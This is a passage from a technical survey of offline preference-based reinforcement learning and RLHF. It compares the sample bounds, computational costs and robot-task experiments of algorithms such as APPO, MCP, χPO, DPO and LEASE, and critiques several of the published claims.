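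The user still has to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ without knowing how well the data cover the target policy, but the choice is no longer circular. A larger value than necessary is safe, although the estimation errors grow in proportion to it.

The transition term looks like FREEHAND-transition's, but the coefficients differ. FREEHAND's $C_P$ divides by the root-mean-square error on the data, while $\tilde C_P$ divides by the smaller average error. If the models disagree only about an action that the target policy always takes and that makes up 1% of the data, $\tilde C_P$ is 100 and $C_P$ is 10. The sample bounds contain the squares of these coefficients, so this term is 100 times as large for MCP. Wang and Zhou's statement that the two methods have sample complexity of the same order is therefore true of the dependence on $\varepsilon$ but not of the dependence on coverage.

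Avoiding confidence sets thus does not require APPO's fourth power. Kang and Oh's later algorithm, PVO, reaches the same rate by a different method. They prove a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and call it rate-optimal.

### What each round has to compute

The repaired bound assumes that MCP finds the worst-case models in every round, which is a harder minimisation than APPO's. APPO fixes its transition model, and each round is a linear program when the states and actions form a table. MCP also varies the transition probabilities, and a policy's value contains products of these probabilities across steps, so the objective is non-convex in general, even for a table.

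The penalty also rules out ordinary dynamic programming, because the worst transitions at one step cannot be found without considering the other steps. Changing the transitions at a state adds a fixed penalty that depends on how often the state occurs in the data. The resulting harm, however, depends on how often the policy reaches that state, which depends on the transitions chosen for earlier steps.

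For some convex model classes, the minimisation is NP-hard from the first round. In the earlier satisfiability example, the data never contain the risky action, so $\mathcal E_2$ is zero for every candidate model. MCP's initial policy takes that action half the time, so finding the worst-case model for this policy reveals whether the formula has a solution. As with FREEHAND-transition, this proves hardness only for the algorithm's step, not for the learning problem itself.

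A solver does not have to find the exact minimum, because the proof only compares the chosen models with the true ones. If the chosen models score higher than the true models, the difference is added to the loss bound for the round. But nobody can check whether they do, since the true models are unknown.

The second and third steps of the loop are easy with a table, but in a large state space they require a fitted policy or value network, which MCP was supposed to avoid. Computing $\pi^t$ in a new state requires the values $Q^1,\dots,Q^{t-1}$ there. Estimating each of these by simulation requires running an earlier policy, which depends on still earlier values, and this recursion soon takes too much computation to be practical. The network can be fitted to simulated data, so it needs no more recorded trajectories, but its errors add to the loss and the theorem does not include them.

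MCP is therefore oracle-efficient if one accepts both this harder minimisation and accurate policy evaluation as oracles. Its bounds require less unlabelled data than APPO's, but it needs a stronger optimisation routine. The two algorithms leave open whether this trade-off between data and computation is unavoidable.

### Policies without memory

Wang and Zhou allow both rewards for whole trajectories and target policies that use the entire history. However, MCP's update depends only on the current state and action, so none of its policies uses earlier states or actions.

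Suppose the first transition leads to X or Y with equal probability, and both then lead to Z. The trajectory earns 1 if the action at Z is "left" after X or "right" after Y, and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses its action based on the earlier state can always earn 1. Any policy that depends only on the current state earns one half on average, and so does any mixture of such policies.

If the classes contain only the true reward and the true transition model, there is nothing to estimate, and the theorem implies that MCP's loss approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. But the loss stays at one half, so the theorem is false in the general setting in which Wang and Zhou state it. Several of their lemmas assume policies that map a single state to an action.

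The update is sound if the reward is a sum over steps and the algorithm keeps a separate policy for each step. Wang and Zhou write the update in terms of the expected return of the whole trajectory, including rewards earned before the current state. For a memoryless policy, those earlier rewards add the same amount for every action, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. Like APPO, MCP is restricted to rewards that are sums over steps, while FREEHAND's guarantee also covers rewards for whole trajectories.

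### The comparison with APPO

Wang and Zhou summarise the earlier methods in a table. The rows for the methods with a sample guarantee are as follows.

| Method | Partial coverage is enough | Additional assumption | Tractable implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | yes | linear function approximation | yes |
| FREEHAND | yes | none | no |
| Sim-OPRL | yes | none | no |
| APPO | yes | known transitions or value realizability | yes |
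| MCP | yes | none | yes |

The last column mixes standards. Zhu and colleagues' method solves a concave problem, whereas APPO and MCP run gradient descent on non-convex ones. FREEHAND has no tick, although Zhan and colleagues sketched a gradient-based version of it. The entry "none" for MCP leaves out $M_P$, which must be finite for the published theorem to hold.

Wang and Zhou rightly object that APPO needs a suitable value class, which MCP's sample bound does not require. They also write that APPO does not guarantee near-optimal performance under partial coverage, but this contradicts their own table. Kang and Oh's theorem requires the data to cover only the optimal policy.

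Kang and Oh note that APPO's analysis extends from finite to infinite classes if covering numbers replace the number of candidates. MCP uses bracketing numbers for the same purpose.

### Structured dynamics and the implemented version

Wang and Zhou replace the general coefficients with more specific ones for two kinds of structured transitions. In a factored model, the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few variables from the previous step. With 20 binary variables, three parents each and four actions, the transition model has 1,280 table entries instead of about 4.4 trillion, and coverage matters only for each small group of variables. In a kernelised nonlinear regulator, the next state is a linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise. The transition part of its bound depends on the number of feature directions that occur in the data, so it can be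 finite even with infinitely many features. Both published bounds still contain a version of $M_P$, and neither structure makes planning easy in general. For example, 20 binary variables still give about a million states.

Wang and Zhou's implementation of MCP departs further from the theorem. It trains seven neural transition models and keeps the best five. In each round, it restarts the worst-case search from the maximum likelihood models. By default, it simulates only two steps from a recorded state and compares the resulting reward with that of a five-step recorded segment. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes this comparison, so the subtraction no longer removes the overall reward level, which preferences cannot determine.

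The policy update also includes a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, a second source of pessimism that the analysis does not cover. The program returns the last policy instead of the mixture. The weights default to $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, and Wang and Zhou adjust them for each dataset instead of deriving them from coverage.

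## Preference learning for language models, where transitions are known

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic and known, so it doesn't have to be learned from data. The class of transition models contains only one model, so the transition term in FREEHAND-transition's bound is zero. The language model can generate the $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories that APPO-rollout requires, because each trajectory is text.

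Unlabelled prompts are still useful, because a policy's value is an average over prompts. If returns are between 0 and 1, about 18,400 prompts are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 for a given policy with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. That number does not depend on response length or vocabulary size.

Many methods simplify further by treating the whole response as one action, as Liu and colleagues describe. Given a prompt $x$, the policy generates a response $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, and the episode ends.

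### Coverage of whole responses

Guarantees that need only per-step coverage do not help with text. The state of a language model contains everything written so far, so the last state and the last token together identify the whole response. The coefficients $C_{ST}$ and $C_{TR}$ are therefore equal.

Coverage can worsen exponentially with response length, depending on how much the target policy changes the reference policy's behaviour over the whole response. If the target is twice as likely as the reference to choose each token, the ratio of their probabilities for a 53-token response is about $9\times10^{15}$. If it is only 10% more likely to choose each token, the ratio is about 160 for 53 tokens but $5\times10^{20}$ for 500. If the two policies differ at only three tokens, by a factor of 10 each, the ratio is 1,000 at any length.

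The lower bounds for trajectory coverage also apply to language models, because the reward of a text need not be a sum of rewards for its tokens.

### From DPO to χPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from an objective with a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\mu$:

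$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

The best policy $\pi$ for this objective satisfies $r(x,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}+Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore substitutes $\beta\ln(\pi/\mu)$ for the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and maximises that likelihood over policies.

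Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one function in this loss. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces the logarithm with $\phi(z)=z+\ln z$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\ln\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\mu(a_+\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\mu(a_-\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

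The person preferred $a_+$ to $a_-$, $\Pi$ is the class of policies, and the clip limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$.

The extra $z$ comes from a second penalty, the χ²-divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$ for

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

This $C^\pi$ is a coverage coefficient. It averages the ratio that $C_{TR}$ maximises, so it is never larger than the maximum ratio for the same policy. The logarithm is still needed because the χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough to prevent this.

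Any policy $\hat\pi$ with positive probabilities defines an implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\mu)$. Differentiating the penalised objective shows that $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for this reward, so no separate planning step is needed after the likelihood fit.

### Why the penalty can replace a confidence set

Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward differences on pairs of responses from $\mu$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\hat r$ misjudges a policy's advantage over the reference by at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_r$. FREEHAND would look for the worst case by searching a confidence set. χPO relies on an elementary inequality instead:

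$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon_r\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}.$$

The first term on the right is the χ² penalty, up to a constant, and the second term does not depend on the policy. The penalty therefore offsets the part of the error that grows as a policy moves away from the data.

A KL penalty is too weak to do this. Suppose a policy always generates a response that the reference policy generates once in a million. Then $C^\pi$ is a million and the error can be as large as $1{,}000\,\varepsilon_r$, but the KL divergence is only 13.8.

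For a target policy $\pi^\star$, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}\,\varepsilon_r+\beta\,C^{\pi^\star}+\frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes the policy too timid, and a small one lets it exploit errors in the reward. With the best $\beta$, χPO needs on the order of

$$M=\frac{V^2e^{4R}\,C^{\pi^\star}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled pairs, where $V$ bounds the implicit reward differences and can be as small as $2R$. The data only have to cover the target policy, and coverage enters linearly, whereas APPO's label bound contains $C_{TR}^2$.

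The factor $e^{4R}$ is about 55 for $R=1$ and $2\times10^{17}$ for $R=10$. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier bounds also have one. But FREEHAND's $\kappa^2$ grows only as $e^{2R}$, so the Bradley–Terry model does not explain the larger exponent.

The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^\star}$, which is unknown. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon_r$ removes the need to know $C^{\pi^\star}$, but the label count then scales with $(C^{\pi^\star})^2$, as in APPO.

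### What DPO can guarantee

DPO's guarantee needs data that cover every policy in the class. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the best KL-regularised policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference does. With χPO's penalty, the limit is $1+R/\beta=21$.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to a single prompt. Given $n$ labelled pairs, the reference policy assigns probability $1/2$ to $a_0$, $1/(2n)$ to each of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the remainder to $a_3$. Response $a_0$ has reward 0.5 and $a_3$ has reward 0. One of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the reward class contains both possibilities.

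For $n=100$, there is a 13% chance that the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. Both candidate rewards then fit equally well, and maximum likelihood may select the wrong one. If it does, the DPO policy with $\beta=0.1$ produces the worthless response 60% of the time, and its expected reward is about 0.30 lower than that of always producing $a_0$. With the same wrong reward and the same $\beta$, the χPO policy produces $a_0$ 93% of the time, and its expected reward is only about 0.03 lower.

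A larger $\beta$ helps DPO in this example. With $\beta=0.22$ it loses only about 0.08, and with $\beta=1/\ln n$ its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so these four responses do not show that DPO must fail. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that on some problems no $\beta$ gives DPO a comparable rate. They also show that adding an imitation loss to DPO, which other researchers had proposed as a form of pessimism, does not fix this unless the policy class is convex, and classes of neural language models are not convex.

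χPO's guarantee depends on preferences coming from a reward. People's choices can also be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The natural target is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems where the density ratio for the target is at most 2, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however much data it has. This is a limit on what the data reveal, so more computation would not help.

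### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

The KL penalty looks better if it is part of the goal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, measure a policy by its expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their offline algorithm fits $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood and returns

$$\hat\pi(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

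They call this greedy sampling, because it makes no deduction for uncertainty.

It works because every policy of this form stays close to the reference. For any $\hat r$, the ratio $\hat\pi/\mu$ lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, and the same holds for the optimal policy. Even if $\hat r$ is badly wrong, a response that the reference almost never writes can become at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal policy can be deterministic, so the ratio has no such limit.

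The penalty also makes the objective smooth, which improves the rate. Near the top of a smooth hill, a small step sideways costs height in proportion to the square of the step. In the same way, the loss from using $\hat r$ is at most

$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r-r^\star)^2\big]$$

for some policy $\pi'$ of the same form. The squared error falls as $1/M$, so the number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the theorem requires

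$$M\ \ge\ \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C_\mu\,\frac{\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C_\mu$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues define it with the empirical frequencies in the dataset, which would make it infinite whenever the reference policy can produce a response that the dataset lacks. Their proof instead uses the distributions that generated the data, which give $C_\mu=1$ if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy.

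The rate hides a very large constant when the penalty is weak:

| $\beta$ | $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 1,781 |
| 0.1 | $7.9\times10^{10}$ |
| 0.05 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ |

Maximising reward alone requires a weak penalty. Suppose the target always writes a response that has probability 1/2 under the reference, and the permitted loss of reward is 0.1. The penalty can lower the target's objective value by $\beta\ln2$. Keeping this reduction below 0.05 means setting $\beta\le0.072$, and the bound then requires about $5\times10^{15}$ labels times the logarithm. Because $\beta$ must shrink with $\varepsilon$, maximising unpenalised reward this way needs a number of labels exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

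Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but the example with four responses shows that some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is necessary. Let $\beta=1/(4\ln n)$, which is about 0.054 for $n=100$. If the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, no algorithm can tell which of them is valuable. The optimal penalised value is about 0.71, while no policy averages more than about 0.46 over the two cases. Every algorithm therefore loses at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, with probability above 5%. Guaranteeing a smaller loss with 95% confidence requires more than $n=e^{1/(4\beta)}$ labelled pairs, even though $C_\mu=1$. The true exponent lies between $1/(4\beta)$ and the $2/\beta$ in the theorem.

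Wu and colleagues also prove a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for general preferences, including cyclic ones. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues, whose objective has no penalty. The constant for general preferences is even larger and contains $e^{8/\beta}$.

### DR-PO: resets instead of pessimism

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also uses known transitions, in this case to restart generation partway through stored responses. Feeding a language model the partial text returns it to any earlier state. The algorithm, DR-PO, fits a reward $\hat r$ to the labels, then repeatedly picks a random point in a stored response and generates the rest with the current policy. It scores the results with $\hat r$, fits a value function by least squares, and updates the policy with a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

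This loop uses only maximum likelihood and least squares, with no search for a worst case, so it is oracle-efficient. Its bound on generated responses grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ per round, and the number of rounds also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the bound on the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. As with APPO-rollout, generating these responses adds computing time.

DR-PO pays for the missing pessimism in labels. Chang and colleagues give the requirement as

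$$M=\frac{\big(C_{TR}+C_{SFT}(B)\big)\,\kappa^2\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad B=\frac{108\,H^4R^3\ln^3C_{ST}}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The extra coefficient $C_{SFT}(B)$ is the largest density ratio of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $B$ in every state. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate that Chang and colleagues report treats $C_{SFT}(B)$ as a constant, although $B$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

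For $H=20$, $R=1$, $C_{ST}=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $B$ is about 6 billion. A policy that always picks a token with probability one in a billion under the reference has a KL divergence of only 21. The limit therefore excludes almost no policies, and $C_{SFT}$ becomes the coverage of the worst policy the model can represent. This coverage is already about a million if the reference chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 20 steps. DR-PO's guarantee is then close to that of a greedy method, although a sharper analysis of how far its policies move from the reference could improve it.

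### Where the planning problem goes

χPO consists of a single maximum likelihood fit. The theorem assumes that this fit succeeds, as every guarantee for a neural reward model does. Compared with FREEHAND, χPO has no max–min problem, needs no unlabelled trajectories, and keeps the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. The tension that Kang and Oh described between unlabelled data and computation disappears because the transitions are known.

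Planning can still be hard. Writing a text one token at a time has the same structure as the earlier satisfiability example, so matching FREEHAND's guarantee for all trajectory rewards is hard here too. χPO avoids this difficulty by having a weaker guarantee. Its coefficient $C^{\pi^\star}$ compares probabilities instead of errors, so it stays large when the reference policy rarely writes a solution, even if the reward is known perfectly. Huang and colleagues write that their technique does not appear able to achieve finer coefficients. For arbitrary rewards on whole responses, the satisfiability example shows that the obstacle is partly computational.

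The result also depends partly on the assumption that the policy class contains the best regularised policy. Huang and colleagues call this equivalent to assuming that a reward class contains the true reward. The equivalence holds for distributions over whole responses, but a model that writes one token at a time must also estimate, at each step, how likely each next token is to lead to a good ending. A network that scores finished responses accurately may still be unable to represent these probabilities.

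With an explicit reward model, sampling can replace that knowledge. To sample from χPO's policy, a program can draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probability under χPO's policy to its probability under the reference. This ratio never exceeds $1+R/\beta$, so sampling takes $1+R/\beta$ draws on average, plus a similar number to estimate $Z(x)$ roughly. Keeping $\beta C^{\pi^\star}$ at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta\le\varepsilon/C^{\pi^\star}$. For $C^{\pi^\star}=1{,}000$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that means about 10,000 draws per response.

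Coverage thus affects how much computation is needed, as well as how many labels. A program that can only sample from the base model and score the results cannot avoid this computation. If the base model writes the one good response with probability $1/C$, then $C/10$ samples include it at most 10% of the time, so the program will usually miss it even with a perfect reward model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, examines how the base model affects computation for algorithms that explore.

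All of this assumes that the model writes alone. In a conversation of several turns, the next state also includes the user's reply, and if the model calls a search engine, it includes the search results. The transitions are then unknown again, so stored conversations without labels become useful again as evidence of how users and tools respond. Huang et al. and Wu et al. both leave extending their guarantees to such multi-step problems for future work.

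## What the experiments on these algorithms measured

A robot's transitions are unknown and have to be learned from stored trajectories, unlike those of a language model writing alone. Kang and Oh tested APPO in this setting on eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Wang and Zhou later tested MCP on the same data.

### Recordings and synthetic labels

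The recordings, which Choi and colleagues published in 2024, are medium-replay data, meaning the stored training experience of agents that succeeded about half the time. The datasets hold between 100,000 and 800,000 steps. Each comparison is between two randomly chosen 25-step segments, and the main tests used 500 or 1,000 comparisons. Since 1,000 comparisons contain 50,000 steps, the labelled segments can make up as much as half of the smallest datasets. Labels are therefore far less scarce, relative to the recordings, than in the applications that motivate the theory.

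According to Wang and Zhou's appendix, their labels come from the true reward, as in Kang and Oh's tests. If the total rewards of two segments differ by more than 12.5, the one with the higher total is labeled as preferred. Otherwise the label is a tie. Wang and Zhou write in their introduction, however, that they used "real human feedback".

The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which the better segment sometimes loses. In these experiments the better segment always wins or ties, so the preference curve is a step function, flat except at its jumps. This makes $\kappa$ infinite, so the bounds on the number of labels do not apply to these tests.

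Both teams measured the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the arm completes the task. The theorems bound the expected return instead.

### Succeeding with the wrong reward

Offline learners usually avoid actions that are rare in the data, and on some datasets this is enough to do well whatever reward they are trained with. Suppose every recording shows a robot walking without falling. A learner that stays close to the recordings will walk too, even if it receives the same reward for everything. Anqi Li and colleagues named this the "survival instinct". On such a dataset, a high score does not show that an algorithm has learned anything from the labels.

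Kang and Oh chose the medium-replay data because learners trained on them with random or constant rewards fail. The data contain many failed attempts, so a learner needs some information about the reward to tell good behaviour from bad.

The strength of the effect depends on how a learner treats unfamiliar actions, and APPO and MCP treat them differently. Neither results table includes a run of these algorithms with random or constant rewards, which would have been the most direct check.

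### Success rates

The most informative baseline, MR, fits a reward model to the labels and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. MR has no guarantee like APPO's or MCP's. The table shows success rates in percent, with results for 500 labels before the slash and for 1,000 after it. The second column is for IQL trained on the true rewards.

| Task | IQL, true rewards | MR | APPO | MCP |
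|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 / 8 | 54 / 59 | 56 / 63 |
| Button press, wall | 56 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 70 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 / 27 | 18 / 34 | 7 / 11 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 / 69 | 81 / 81 | 39 / 48 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 / 88 | 27 / 17 | 11 / 21 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 28 / 26 | 24 / 18 | 33 / 34 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 / 98 | 88 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 79 / 89 | 76 / 77 | 80 / 83 |
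| Average | 86 | 49 / 51 | 54 / 56 | 49 / 54 |

Kang and Oh rank five methods in each of 16 settings (eight tasks, each with two label counts). APPO's average rank is 2.125 and MR's is about 2.31, a total difference of three places across all 16 settings. Each has a higher success rate than the other in eight settings. The other three methods do worse on average, with success rates of about 40%, 27% and 15%.

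APPO and MR use the same reward model, so the large differences between them arise when they train the policy. On the button task with a wall, MR, which trains IQL on the learned reward, almost never succeeds, while IQL trained on the true rewards succeeds 56% of the time. The learned reward is evidently why MR fails there, yet APPO uses the same reward and succeeds more often than IQL does with the true rewards. On the sweep task, MR succeeds 87% of the time, so the learned reward is good enough, and a lack of labels is unlikely to explain APPO's success rate of 17 to 27%.

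Wang and Zhou's table adds MCP, which has an average rank of 2.250, ahead of APPO at 2.813 and MR at 2.875. By average success rate, APPO is ahead of both, with 55.0% against 51.2% for MCP and 50.0% for MR. MCP scores an average of about 6 points higher than APPO in 11 of the 16 settings, but about 25 points lower on average in the other five. The largest gap is on the dial task with 500 labels, where MCP reaches 38.67% and APPO 80.96%.

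In seven of the 11 settings where MCP is ahead, the difference is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Wang and Zhou's claim that MCP "overwhelmingly outperforms APPO for the majority of the tasks" is too strong for these results.

### How comparable the scores are

Kang and Oh averaged their results over five training runs with different random seeds, and Wang and Zhou over three. Kang and Oh reran MR but took the other baseline scores from Choi and colleagues. Wang and Zhou took all the baseline scores in their main table, including APPO's, from earlier papers. They trained MCP for 100,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for APPO.

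The two teams also chose settings differently. Kang and Oh used the same weight $\lambda$ for every task in their main table, while Wang and Zhou adjusted MCP's weights for each dataset. Their sensitivity tests show how much this can matter. For the "sweep into" task with 1,000 labels, they varied the weight $\lambda_2$ of the transition penalty:

| $\lambda_2$ | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
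| Success rate (%) | 20.8 | 23.6 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 25.7 |

The main table contains the highest of these scores. With $\lambda_2$ at its default value of 0.01, MCP would have scored slightly below MR's 26.0%. Wang and Zhou conclude that the success rate "changes only mildly", which understates a range from 21 to 34%. If they chose the weights by success rate, they used information that a strictly offline learner does not have, because measuring success requires running the policy in the environment.

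Results on other data are mixed. Kang and Oh tested two tasks with recordings that combined expert, partly random and fully random behaviour. On the dial task, APPO succeeded 32% of the time with 500 labels and 39% with 1,000, compared with 16% and 26% for MR. Wang and Zhou built datasets for two simulated walking robots with many more joints. On these datasets, MCP's average return was 9% and 14% higher than MR's, while APPO's was 14% and 16% lower. Wang and Zhou give no standard deviations for these averages, which come from three runs.

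### What the ablations test

Wang and Zhou also removed parts of MCP one at a time on the lever task with 1,000 labels. The policy made little progress when they removed either the penalty on the reward or the penalty on the transition model. They conclude that these penalties prevent overly optimistic policies.

Removing a penalty makes MCP more pessimistic because the worst-case reward or transition model no longer has to fit the data. This helps explain why a policy trained against such models learns little.

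Testing whether pessimism helps requires making the penalties very large, so that MCP plans with the fitted models alone. The sensitivity tests increase the penalties, but not that far. On the drawer task, raising the reward weight $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 lowers the success rate from 99% to 86%, and raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.03 to 1 lowers it to 80%. This suggests that some pessimism about both models is useful, at least on this task.

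Two further ablations changed the form of the objective. Removing the subtraction of the reference policy's value made training unstable, which fits the theory's reason for including it. A version that updated the policy through learned values improved at first and then got worse.

### More labels

Both teams varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000. Kang and Oh report that with as few as 100 labels, APPO can outperform IQL trained on the true rewards. Wang and Zhou report that MCP keeps a relatively high success rate with 100 labels.

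In the main tables, doubling the number of labels $M$ from 500 to 1,000 raises the average success rate by about 2 points for APPO and MR and by 5 for MCP. All three remain at least 30 points below IQL trained with the true rewards. If a lack of labels caused this gap and the resulting errors shrank as $1/\sqrt M$, doubling $M$ would have closed 29% of it, or about 10 points. The gap in success rates need not shrink at the same rate as errors in the return, but the small gains suggest that other errors matter more than those from a lack of labels.

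Wang and Zhou also tested noisy labels on the drawer task, reversing each label with a fixed probability. MCP's success rate fell more slowly than MR's. These reversals are equally likely in clear and close comparisons, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model, labeling mistakes occur mostly in close ones.

### More unlabelled data

The algorithms' bounds differ most in the number of unlabelled trajectories, but only Kang and Oh varied this number in their experiments. In an appendix, they kept the number of labels at 1,000 and trained APPO and MR on medium-replay datasets of different sizes. They report that MR's success rate fluctuates with dataset size, while APPO's changes more gradually. Wang and Zhou's test of "dataset size" varied only the number of labels.

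Kang and Oh's test does not show whether APPO needs unlabelled data in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Distinguishing this rate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ requires measuring the loss in return over a wide range of dataset sizes. The neural version of APPO also lacks the transition model that the theorem assumes, so its rate could differ from the theorem's.

Neither team ran FREEHAND or Sim-OPRL, the methods with the tighter bounds on unlabelled data, so their experiments don't show how much extra data APPO needs in exchange for easier computation. A fairer test would use problems with few states, where APPO's minimisation is a linear program. If the problems were very small, one could also solve FREEHAND's max–min problem by brute force.

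### Computing time

Wang and Zhou timed 100,000 training steps of each algorithm on the same graphics card. MR took 23 minutes, MCP 34 and APPO 37. Finding the worst-case reward and transition model took 24 of MCP's 34 minutes.

By this measure, pessimism raises the computing time by about half to two thirds. But the programs take a fixed number of gradient steps, whether or not they reach the minimum that the theorems require. The times are therefore consistent with MCP's exact minimisation being NP-hard for some model classes. Neither team measured how close the programs came to the minimum.

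### Stretching a few labels over many trajectories

Other methods make more use of unlabelled data. A common approach, which MR follows, is to learn a reward from a few comparisons, use it to assign rewards to a much larger dataset, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) show how this can go wrong in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

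In their example, the best route from state $s_1$ runs through $s_3$ to $s_5$, and the data contain it in full. The data also contain a step from $s_1$ to $s_4$ and, in a different trajectory, a step from $s_4$ to $s_5$. The learned reward for the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 3, but the true reward is 2. An algorithm that joins pieces of different trajectories therefore prefers the route through $s_4$, although no single trajectory in the data follows that whole route.

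A larger dataset has more pieces to join, and so more chances for such errors. Tu and colleagues' algorithm, DTR, therefore starts by imitating complete recorded trajectories, taking their estimated returns into account, and gradually gives more weight to the learned values.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates additional comparisons instead. It fits a transition model to the recordings and simulates pairs of trajectories in it, as Sim-OPRL does. But a reward model trained on about 100 real labels, rather than a person, predicts which trajectory is better. The algorithm then trains the reward model further on these artificial labels.

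LEASE keeps an artificial label only if the reward model is confident and its three component networks roughly agree. On three robot-hand tasks, this filter raised the share of correct labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one in eight was still wrong. A wrong label can pass the filter if all three networks have learned the same mistake, and training on that label reinforces the mistake.

The tests used D4RL, another collection of simulated robot tasks. People provided the labels for its locomotion tasks. The table shows average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL is another standard offline algorithm.

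| Tasks and offline algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE comes close to or exceeds the result with 2,000 labels in three of the four rows. In the fourth, locomotion with IQL, it closes only about a tenth of the gap. Most of its gain for locomotion with CQL comes from one dataset, where its score has a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs.

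LEASE with CQL averages 63.6 on the locomotion tasks with only 20 labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the rewards. The survival instinct could also explain it, since CQL strongly favours recorded behaviour. Training with a constant reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

LEASE has theoretical guarantees, but they are weaker than those of FREEHAND, APPO or MCP. The bound on the reward model's error contains a term proportional to the share of wrong artificial labels, and generating more pairs does not shrink that term. The policy guarantee compares LEASE's final policy only with the policy that collected the data, so it does not ensure that LEASE finds the best policy the data cover. This guarantee also depends on how reward errors carry over to the final policy, which nobody can know in advance, and it does not specify how many unlabelled trajectories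 are enough.

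## Choosing an algorithm: the bounds compared on one worked problem

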